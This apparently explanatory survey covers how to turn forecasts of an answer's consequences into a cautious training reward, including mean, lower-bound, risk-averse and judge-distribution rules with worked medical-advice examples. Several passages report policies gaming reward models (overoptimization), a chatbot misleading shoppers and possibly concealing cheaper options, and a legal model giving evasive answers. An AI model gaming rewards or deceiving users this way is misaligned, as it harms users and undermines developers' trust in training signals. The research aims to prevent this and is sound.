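# Pessimistic and risk-sensitive rewards from uncertain predictions of consequences

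## Rewarding a response for its predicted consequences

A pessimistic or risk-sensitive reward is a training score for an AI system that is set below the average forecast outcome, either because the forecast may be wrong or because some of the outcomes are very bad. Developers need such scores when they train a model on what its answers would lead to. A second model, the consequence forecaster, predicts what would happen if someone acted on an answer. It can make many predictions for the same answer, but training uses only one number. The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the predictions into that number, and it largely determines how careful the trained model becomes.

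### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, the response gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The classic version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments of which responses are better and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model accordingly. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

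A reward model has errors, and a policy that maximizes the score alone may end up exploiting them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The resulting KL-regularized objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, r the reward and π₀ the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. A response that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy did enters that average as log 10, about 2.3. The coefficient β sets the price of each unit of divergence in units of reward.

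*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Only differences in reward matter, because training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e raised to the difference in their rewards divided by β.

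### Overoptimization

The KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model but does not repair the flaw. Overoptimization is training so hard against an imperfect reward that the reward rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made early, careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. As they optimized against the small models, the large model's score rose and then fell. When they optimized by drawing n responses and keeping the one the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b).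 In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the large model's score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Part of the mechanism is selecting responses for high scores. Suppose that the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. A high score then reflects both quality and noise, and if the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is noise. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise could slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. The decline they measured must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of error.

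*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far it is safe to optimize to the amount of preference data. In its theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. The experiments used a judge with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The results fit the predicted dependence on M well, but a plain log M fit almost equally well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

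The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It also reports that refitting a reward model to fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the one before.

Still, an imperfect reward need not produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every response by the same constant. Such a model ranks them all correctly, so picking the top scorer does no harm. Errors do harm when optimization steers the model toward them, as it did in the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026). The reward there favored surface features of legal writing and did not penalize abstaining. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon,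 its accuracy fell, and it stopped committing to a conclusion. Evasive answers can therefore come from a badly designed reward as well as from a deliberately cautious one.

### Why score consequences at all

A human rater usually judges a response right after reading it. But the value of advice depends on what happens afterwards, which the rater has to guess from text the policy wrote. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the expected value under this guess the foresight value. They worry that training can raise this value without improving the outcome.

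A study with 200 people and a shopping chatbot tested this. Each participant needed a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. A model trained on immediate feedback was rated 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards, with a regret rate of 0.64. The true utility of its users' choices averaged −0.16, worse than buying nothing (0). A model trained by hindsight simulation, in which raters see simulated outcomes before they judge, was rated 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, but the first model's rating fell by more than a full point on a five-point scale.

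Scoring outcomes also lets a designer reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which is not possible if the system only learns to imitate human actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this point but also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect score of outcomes produces catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its true environment, which is a strong idealization. A policy that learns from forecasts is worse in one respect, because it can gain reward from mistakes in the forecaster as well as mistakes in the scoring.

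### From many futures to one number

Suppose a user asks for medical advice. The policy can give full advice (response A) or partial advice (response B). The forecaster draws 100 futures for each response, and each future receives a value.

| Response | Value in the predicted futures | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: full advice | +10 in 97 futures, −100 in 3 | 6.7 |
| B: partial advice | +5 in all 100 | 5.0 |

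The training objective needs a single reward r(x, y) for each response, because each policy update depends on which response to make more likely and by how much. A list of 100 values must therefore be combined into one number. Decision theory distinguishes the values of the outcomes, their probabilities, and a norm for combining the two (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). The orthodox norm is the mean, or expected value, which is higher for A. With β = 1, training on the mean would multiply the odds of A over B by e^1.7, about 5.5, so a policy that began at even odds would give full advice 85% of the time. With β = 10, it would do so only 54% of the time. Any aggregation rule that scores A below 5 shifts the policy toward B instead.

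A's lead is fragile. If p is the probability of the serious harm, A's mean is 10 − 110p, which drops below 5 once p passes 1/22, or about 4.5%. A is still ahead with a mean of 5.6 if 4 futures in 100 are harmful, but falls behind with a mean of 4.5 if 5 are.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Perhaps the 3% is exactly right. Some patients have an undiagnosed condition, nobody can tell which ones, and the same advice helps 97 people and injures three. This is outcome uncertainty (the technical term is aleatoric): spread that remains even with a perfect forecaster. Or perhaps the forecaster has the rate wrong, having learned from few cases of this sort. Doubt about whether the forecaster itself is right is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives the usual test for telling them apart: gathering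 more data about the phenomenon reduces model uncertainty and leaves outcome uncertainty where it was. (Drawing 10,000 futures instead of 100 does neither. It only gives a sharper picture of what the forecaster already predicts.)

The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in practice because they add up. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) work through a simple case with several forecasting models whose predictions are normally distributed. The variance of the predicted value is proportional to the sum of two terms, one for the spread within each model's predictions and one for the disagreement between the models. A penalty on the total spread therefore discourages both actions whose outcomes are truly random and actions the models had too little data to predict well, without distinguishing between them.

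### Pessimism and risk aversion

Pessimism means lowering a reward because its estimate is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) motivates it with a choice between two actions, one of which has a slightly higher estimated reward but a far less certain estimate. A method that treats the estimates as exact chooses the less certain action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal version of pessimism that values each option at its lowest expected value across all the probability distributions the evidence allows. If the evidence puts the rate of harm from full advice anywhere between 1% and 6%, A's expected value lies between 8.9 and 3.4. The pessimist scores A at 3.4 and prefers B.

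Risk aversion is a value judgment that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, even when the probabilities are known. Someone who enjoys a second cup of coffee as much as the first may still prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) expresses this attitude as a formula. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by a function w of the probability of getting at least that far. The result is the ordinary mean if w(p) = p, while w(p) = p² gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. In Buchak's example, a risky start-up job has an expected value of 4.01 against 4 for a stable job, but only 3.10 under the squared weights. The same weights give response A a score of −100 + 0.97² × 110, about 3.5, and B again scores higher.

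The formulas for pessimism and risk aversion can even coincide. Rigter and colleagues use the fact that every risk measure in a broad class (the "coherent" ones) equals a mean under the worst reweighting of the probabilities within some permitted set. But pessimism and risk aversion respond differently to evidence. If a large clinical study fixes the rate of harm at exactly 3%, the range of rates that pessimism considers shrinks to a point, A's pessimistic score returns to 6.7, and full advice scores highest. The risk-averse score stays at 3.5. Pessimism therefore suits a developer who wants caution to fade as the forecaster improves, while risk aversion suits one who thinks that three injured patients should count for more than they do in the mean.

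Whether anyone ought to be risk-averse in this sense is disputed. Defenders of expected value will say that if −100 already measures how bad the injury is, giving it extra weight counts the injury twice. Another long-standing worry is that people who depart from expected value make plans they later have reason to abandon. Buchak argues that none of the standard arguments shows expected value to be the only rational norm. For someone designing a reward, the dispute is partly about where to account for a harm's seriousness, since much of it can go into either the harm's value or the rule for weighting outcomes.

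Of the main cautious rules, lower confidence bounds and penalties for disagreement among forecasters respond to model uncertainty. Conditional value at risk (the average of the worst outcomes) and heavier weights on predicted harms respond to outcome uncertainty. However, conditional value at risk responds to both kinds of uncertainty when a developer applies it to the pooled predictions of several forecasters, as Rigter and colleagues do.

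### What caution costs, and what it may miss

If the forecast is right, choosing B leaves the user worse off than full advice would by an average of 1.7 points per question. The user ends up 5 points worse off in 97 of the 100 futures and 105 points better off in the other three. Before adopting a cautious rule, a developer needs to know how much it reduces helpfulness across all the questions people ask.

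The other question is whether the rule protects against harms that the forecaster never predicted. Partial advice might lead some users to put off seeing a doctor. If none of B's 100 futures contains that outcome, B keeps its score of 5 with no spread across the futures. A cautious rule computed from those futures will then prefer B to A, and nothing in them will show that a harm was missed.

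## From simulated outcomes to scores

Before an aggregation rule is applied, the policy proposes a response, the forecaster simulates what might follow, and a scorer assigns a value to each simulated future. Training then receives either one number or a set of values with probabilities. A rare harm can be lost at any of these steps, and even a cautious aggregation rule cannot account for it, because the rule uses only the values it receives.

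### The steps in one system

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted a chatbot that asks useful questions instead of answering vague requests at once. For each response the chatbot proposes, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. A scorer then values the whole conversation. It adds a score for the task, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, to a language-model judge's rating of engagement between 0 and 1, and subtracts up to one point for length. The reward is the expected score,

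r(x, y) = E[R(x, y, f)]

where f is a simulated continuation of the conversation and R is the score. In simulated conversations about hard math problems, the best version of the trained model solved 16.5% of them, against 11% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model with an instruction to ask questions. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

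The value of a predicted future can also be its probability of success. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) trains agents in text environments where the only reward comes at the end, for completing the task. A world model predicts what the agent would observe after an action, and a second model estimates the chance of success from there. This estimate becomes a training label.

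The comparison between actions depends on the scoring scale as much as on the forecast. In the medical question from the previous section, suppose a judge scores futures from 1 to 9, giving 9 when full advice helps, 6 for partial advice, and 1 when full advice leads to the injury. With 3 injuries in 100 futures, full advice averages 8.76 and partial advice 6. Full advice would stay ahead until injuries reached 37.5% of futures, whereas on the original scale it fell behind at about 4.5%. The forecast is the same on both scales, but a minimum score of 1 leaves little room to reflect how bad the injury is.

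### Keeping the forecast apart from the advice

A forecast is a poor basis for a reward if the policy can change it by talking. When a chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects 8K, and a forecaster that reads the same conversation may predict it too. Liang and colleagues designed hindsight simulation, the method behind the shopping study described earlier, to block this route. It replaces the foresight value with a hindsight value, the user's expected utility under the world model's beliefs instead of the user's own. The advice may still affect what the user decides to do. It should not affect the prediction of what follows from that decision, and a developer can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make it more wrong by exaggerating. (It could still gain by steering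 customers toward purchases that the world model happens to overrate.)

The main experiments took place in a simulated marketplace with ten product categories. Each customer chose among three items with eight features each, and the description of each feature was favorable, unfavorable or missing. As in the study with people, only the chatbot could see these descriptions. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and also served as the world model. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that failed their requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For instance, if the customer required 8K resolution and two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77.

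The researchers trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B, on feedback given before or after the simulated outcome, with these results:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below that of buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, customers were less satisfied but made better purchases. In the last row, a much smaller world model kept most of the benefit, which is encouraging if the forecaster's accuracy is in doubt, but the outcomes here were simple because an item either had the required feature or did not. The simulated customers seem to have been realistic for this task. In a check on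 ten scenarios with 30 people each, the model's preferred store matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

A simulated outcome can be correct and still omit a consequence that matters. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome correctly showed that the purchased dishwasher had adjustable racks, but it didn't cover the other model, so the feedback didn't reveal that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tested a version that gives the evaluator full information about the outcome.

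Hindsight simulation's objective is an average over simulated outcomes, so it is not cautious in itself. Suppose one television certainly has 8K resolution and another, at half the price, has it with probability 0.8. On the marketplace scale, the cheaper one scores 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not, an average of 0.6. The certain one scores 0.5 if the cheaper one has 8K and 1 if it does not, which also averages 0.6. The two get the same average score, although the cheaper one has a one-in-five chance of lacking 8K.

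### Likelihood in words

In the marketplace, the consequences of advice end with a purchase. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast more distant ones, such as effects on employment or public trust. Given a prompt and a response, a language model builds a graph by listing events the response could cause, then events those could cause, and so on. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years. The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity, identifies the groups of people they would affect, and describes those groups' likely concerns. The original model uses this description to revise its response, and training on preference pairs then teaches it to produce responses like the revised ones. The forecast therefore influences training through preferences between texts rather than through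 a numerical reward.

The revised responses did well when GPT-4o compared them with responses from other methods, on 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. When a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna wrote the responses, they won 92% to 95% of comparisons with three other methods on AdvBench, whose harmful requests are short and direct. They won only 52% to 61% on WildGuardMix, where some prompts hide the request in a long story. When GPT-4o-mini wrote both the responses and the forecasts, the revised responses won 50% to 55% of comparisons on WildGuardMix and lost 39% to 41%.

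Sun and colleagues also made a set of 100 prompts about indirect harm. These contain nothing openly harmful, but acting on a model's answer could hurt someone. A language model drafted the prompts and human annotators checked them. Using simulated consequences improved detection of such prompts by more than 20%.

These results show that thinking through consequences helps a model notice harm, but they are weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The researchers classified the errors in the simulated chains and found that 71.6% were causal, meaning that an event did not plausibly follow from what came before. They also tested the system on a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the user asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The forecaster predicted investigations and public outcry, and the revised answer advised against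 the plan. The prompt left out names and dates but kept the test-detecting software, the scandal's most recognizable detail, so the model may have remembered the outcome instead of predicting it.

The coarse labels are a serious limitation for a cautious reward. In the medical example, the best choice changes between injury rates of 3% and 6%, yet a forecaster would probably label both "low". Chains of events make the problem worse, because each label gives the likelihood of an event once the earlier ones have happened. Three "medium" steps in a row have a joint probability of 22% if each has a probability of 0.6, but only 2.7% if each has 0.3.

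The search also favors likely events. It stops at a maximum depth, or earlier if every event at the current level has a low likelihood. When it stops early, a severe consequence that would follow from those unlikely events never enters the graph. Sun and colleagues note that their system does not model the uncertainty in event paths, and that good probability estimates are hard to obtain.

### Counting futures

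In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a conversation between language-model agents, took the same action from that state 50 times, and recorded the other parties' responses and the outcome each time. They grouped similar responses into clusters. Each cluster's probability is its share of the 50 trials, and its value is the average outcome of the trials in that cluster. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the clusters, probabilities and average values from the visible conversation and the proposed action.

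Their introductory example shows why one predicted future is not enough. A seller can ask $90, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.6, or $80, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.9. Acceptance is the most likely response to both offers, so $90 looks better if only the most likely response is predicted. When the chance of rejection is included, the expected revenue is $54 from asking $90 and $72 from asking $80.

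Pham and colleagues use the forecasts to choose among an agent's proposed actions during a conversation, not to train the agent. Even so, their comparisons bear directly on how much of a forecast to keep. In a simulated marketplace negotiation, the agent playing the customer achieved these average utilities:

| Forecast used to choose an action | Customer utility |
|---|---|
| None | 195.5 |
| One predicted future | 206.1 |
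| A predicted average, with no futures described | 208.7 |
| The average of 30 separately sampled futures | 255.6 |
| Clusters with probabilities, supervised training only | 261.3 |
| Clusters with probabilities, plus reinforcement learning | 272.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering many futures instead of one. It is less certain that clusters work better than sampled futures. With the same amount of supervised training, clusters scored less than 6 points higher, and the standard deviation between training runs was about 10. The rest of their lead appeared after further training that the sampled-futures method did not receive. In another environment, predicting clusters took about one-sixteenth as many tokens as sampling 30 futures.

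More surprisingly, the forecaster that predicted averages directly made larger errors than the one that used clusters. In the negotiation, its normalized prediction error was 0.171, against 0.139 for the clusters with the same kind of training. An agent that maximizes expected utility needs only an accurate average, but describing the possible responses separately seems to have helped the model estimate that average.

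The probabilities also mattered. Customer utility fell from 272.8 to 254.6 when the researchers gave every cluster the same probability, and to 243.9 when they kept only the most likely response. The full method had the best average on 13 of 15 measures across five environments. However, every participant was a language model, so the predicted frequencies describe how those models respond, and it is untested whether they would hold for people.

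### What a cluster's average hides

A cluster of similar responses can contain very different outcomes. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 futures for full medical advice the user follows it at once, and in the other 20 the user asks a question before doing so. Suppose also that all three injuries occur among the 80. The average value of the larger cluster is

(77 × 10 − 3 × 100) / 80 ≈ 5.9

and the average value of the smaller one is 10. Together they give the correct overall mean, 0.8 × 5.875 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.7. But the value of −100 has vanished. The worst value in the forecast is now 5.9, which is better than the 5 that partial advice always gives. Even an extremely cautious rule that scores each response by its worst cluster would choose full advice.

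Variance measures how much a forecast loses by storing only the averages of the two clusters. The 100 original futures have a variance of about 352, and the difference between the two averages accounts for only 2.7 of this. The forecast discards the other 99%, which lies within the clusters.

Pham and colleagues recognize that averages are enough when utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes, but give only an approximation otherwise. One of their environments has a utility that isn't a weighted sum, which combines several measures of how well an agent shares and protects information. Computing this utility within each cluster before averaging gave a score of 0.246, compared with 0.237 for averaging the measures first. Cautious rules need even more detail because they depend on individual bad outcomes. The researchers also say that the filters they apply to predicted averages are not safety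 mechanisms.

The averages are a design choice, since the training data contain the outcomes of all 50 trials. A forecaster could also learn to report the lowest values in each cluster, which are needed to compute conditional value at risk. Fifty trials is still a small sample for rare harms. If the true rate of injury is 3%, there is a 22% chance that 50 trials contain no injuries and a 19% chance that they contain three or more injuries, which is enough to push the mean for full advice below that of partial advice.

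### Reading a judge's scores

The scorer can discard information too. When a language model rates a text from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score before it produces one. Developers usually keep only the most probable score, the mode, though they could instead take the probability-weighted mean. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that the mode gives the same number for many different distributions. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on 7 and one that splits it between 7 and 3 can both return 7.

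Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared ways to get a verdict from these distributions. They asked four language models which of two responses was better and checked the verdicts against human preferences. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, and much of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o scored each response separately without giving reasons, the modes tied on 17% of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. On those pairs, the mean was still higher for the right response 72% of the time. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually works better than taking the most likely score, though the best way to combine several judges depended on the task and the judges.

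Wang and colleagues also tested a cautious reading, the risk-averse mean. It subtracts a measure of downside spread called the lower semideviation:

risk-averse mean = E[X] − √E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²]

Only values below the mean contribute to the penalty. Applied to the predicted futures for the medical question, the three readings give:

| Reading | A: full advice | B: partial advice |
|---|---|---|
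| Mode | 10 | 5 |
| Mean | 6.7 | 5 |
| Risk-averse mean | −11.8 | 5 |

The injuries have no effect on the mode but a large effect on the risk-averse mean, because a value 106.7 below the mean adds 18.5 to the penalty even at 3% probability.

In the experiments, however, the risk-averse mean made little difference compared with the ordinary mean. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.0% with the mode, 88.0% with the mean and 88.4% with the risk-averse mean. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.2%, 79.3% and 79.9%, and on a second benchmark risk aversion lowered its accuracy slightly, from 81.5% to 81.4%. These results provide little evidence about the value of caution in training, because the benchmarks test which response people prefer, not which one carries a small risk of disaster, and Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores.

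The spread across simulated futures represents uncertainty about what will happen, whereas the spread in a judge's scores reflects how unsure the judge is about rating a given text. For example, a judge may be certain that an injury deserves the lowest score even though the injury is unlikely. Scoring each future on its own keeps these two kinds of uncertainty separate. They become hard to separate if a developer asks for one score for a response and its possible consequences together.

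The spread of a judge's predictions is also not a dependable sign that the judge may be wrong. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) asked a judge to predict how human annotators would split over whether one sentence follows from another. The judge's error was three times the unavoidable error from sampling the annotators, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. Neither that confidence nor the spread of the predictions tracked the error. Using an estimate of model uncertainty to choose which items most needed expert labels removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total spread with the same number of labels. A simple rule based on how many labels each item already had did as well as the estimate of model uncertainty.

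### Written reasoning narrows the spread

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues found that this makes the distribution of scores much narrower. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. They attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. The probabilities it assigns to the scores depend on the argument it has already written, though a different argument might have led to a different score.

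Asking GPT-4o to explain itself would weaken a cautious rule that relies on this spread. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation would shrink by about three-fifths, even though the response and its consequences have not changed.

Studies disagree on whether the explanation makes the judge more accurate. When Wang and colleagues had judges give scores and used the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model resisted every tested bias better when it reasoned first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that without reasoning, judges generally became less consistent on clear-cut comparisons. On difficult comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

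A developer who wants both the reasoning and the spread could run the judge several times, with different reasoning each time, and pool the resulting distributions. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but a related result suggests that it is better to pool distributions before choosing a verdict. They showed Llama-3.1-8B each pair of responses in both orders, since its verdict often depended on which came first. Accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1% when they combined the two distributions and then took the most likely verdict, compared with 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined those.

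## Lower confidence bounds

The average over a response's simulated futures is an estimate with some error. Training favors the responses with the highest estimates. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest ones tend to be too high, because overestimated responses are more likely to rank highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and suggested that it may explain some of decision makers' distrust of formal analyses. A lower confidence bound counters the overestimation by scoring each response at its estimate minus a margin for error.

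### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Real differences between the options reduce this disappointment only slowly. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, according to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007 (their original paper gave 0.22). With equal options, the average overestimate rises to 1.54 for ten options and 3.24 for a thousand. A language model chooses among far more responses than that.

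A margin is useful only when some estimates are noisier than others. If all were equally noisy, it would lower every score by the same amount, which would have no effect because training depends only on differences in reward. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with options whose estimates are averages of different numbers of observations. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and 100 observations, so its standard error is 0.1. Ten others have a true value of 0 and one observation each, with a standard error of 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten gets a higher estimate than the good option. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from every estimate, the usual margin for one-sided 95% confidence, reduces that chance to about 7%.

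### Subtracting a margin

For a response whose N simulated futures have mean m and standard deviation s, the rule is

lower bound = m − z · s/√N

where z sets the level of confidence and s/√N is the standard error. In the medical example, the 100 futures for full advice (response A) have a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 18.8, so the standard error is 1.88. With z = 1.645, A scores about 3.6. The futures for partial advice (response B) are all worth 5, so B has no margin and scores 5. B wins. If a policy starts at even odds and trains on these scores with β = 1, it gives full advice 20% of the time, compared with 85% when it trains on the means.

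The 95% applies to one response at a time. Among 100 candidate responses, about five will have true values below their bounds, and optimization will favor those five. A standard conservative correction gives each bound a 0.05% chance of failure, so that all 100 hold at once with 95% probability. This raises z to 3.29 and lowers A's score to 0.5. The margin grows slowly as candidates are added, and a million would require a z of about 5.3.

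Smith and Winkler proposed a different remedy, Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate toward what is typical for options of that kind, and pulls harder on noisier estimates. Suppose that responses to such questions have true values averaging 4, with a standard deviation of 2. If errors and true values are both normally distributed, the adjusted value of A is

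4 + (6.7 − 4) · 2²/(2² + 1.88²) ≈ 5.4

B's estimate has no sampling error and stays at 5, so full advice still scores higher. The adjustment is meant to give the most accurate value, and it removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distribution of true values is right. A lower confidence bound is deliberately too low and requires no assumption about typical values, but using it means rejecting some responses that are better on average.

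### Harms that have not appeared

The standard error is a poor guide to rare harms. If none of A's sampled futures contained an injury, all of them would be worth +10, so the standard deviation and the margin would both be zero. A would score 10, although a small sample can easily miss a 3% risk.

A better bound asks how common the harm could be without appearing. If its probability is p, the chance that N independent futures all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

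p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N this is close to 3/N. A similar calculation works when some harms have appeared. Valuing A at the upper bound, as 10 − 110p, gives these scores:

| Futures | Injuries among them | Upper bound on injury rate | Value of A at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% | 1.7 |

It therefore takes 65 futures without an injury, not 50, to put full advice ahead of partial advice. The last row also shows that the standard-error rule was too lenient for three injuries in 100 futures. The rule gave A a score of 3.6, which corresponds to an injury rate of only 5.8%.

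This bound requires the developer to decide which unseen harms to consider, and that choice can affect the result more than the arithmetic does. So far, the calculation has counted possible injuries only for full advice. Suppose partial advice can also lead to an outcome worth −100 by delaying a visit to a doctor. That outcome could have a rate as high as 3.0% without appearing in B's 100 futures. At that rate, B is worth 1.9 and its lead over A shrinks to 0.2.

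### Sampling error is not forecaster error

More futures shrink the margin. If 3% of them always contain an injury, the lower bound for A, using the standard error, rises as follows:

| Futures drawn | Lower bound for A |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 330 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 |

With more than about 330 sampled futures, full advice again scores higher than partial advice, although the extra samples add no information about patients. Suppose the true injury rate is 6%, which makes full advice worth 3.4. With 10,000 futures, a forecaster that puts the rate at 3% gives full advice a "95% lower bound" of 6.4, almost twice the true value. The bound for unseen harms has the same limit. It covers only what the forecaster would produce if sampled for long enough, so it cannot cover an outcome to which the forecaster assigns zero probability.

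The margin guards against the forecaster's own error only if N counts evidence about the world. If the 3% comes from 100 recorded patients, the standard error is 1.88 however many futures the developer draws. But a language model did not learn the rate from a list of cases that anyone can count. A common substitute is to train several forecasters and use their disagreement as the margin. The theory of pessimism describes what a valid margin achieves, assuming one exists.

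### What a valid margin guarantees

Jin and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. They call a margin Γ an uncertainty quantifier if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error of every estimate at once. The pessimistic rule picks the response with the highest r̂ − Γ, where r̂ is the estimated reward.

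For a single choice, the guarantee takes one line to prove. Let r be the true reward, y* the best response and ŷ the one the rule picks. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2Γ(y*)

The outer inequalities hold because the margin covers the error at both responses, and the middle one holds because ŷ has the highest lowered score. The loss from choosing ŷ is therefore at most twice the margin of the best response. A rule that ignores the margin has a loss of up to Γ(y*) plus the margin of the response it picks, which can be far larger because such a rule tends to pick a response with a large error.

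When decisions unfold over several steps, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues works backward from the last one. It estimates the value of each action, subtracts the margin, and uses the lowered values to evaluate the step before. The total loss is then at most

2 · E*[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H]

where H is the number of steps and E* is the average over the situations and actions that the best policy would meet. Uncertainty about any other path does not enter the bound. The dataset may contain mostly bad decisions, and the learned policy can still do better than the people or programs that produced them.

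The margin depends on how well the data cover each action. In the simplest case, it is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the action appears in the data in the same situation. More generally, Jin and colleagues describe each action by a set of numerical features, and the margin is large if the data contain few actions with similar features. When the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number K of recorded episodes grows. For environments that are linear in these features, Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, although pessimism is not the only approach that performs this well.

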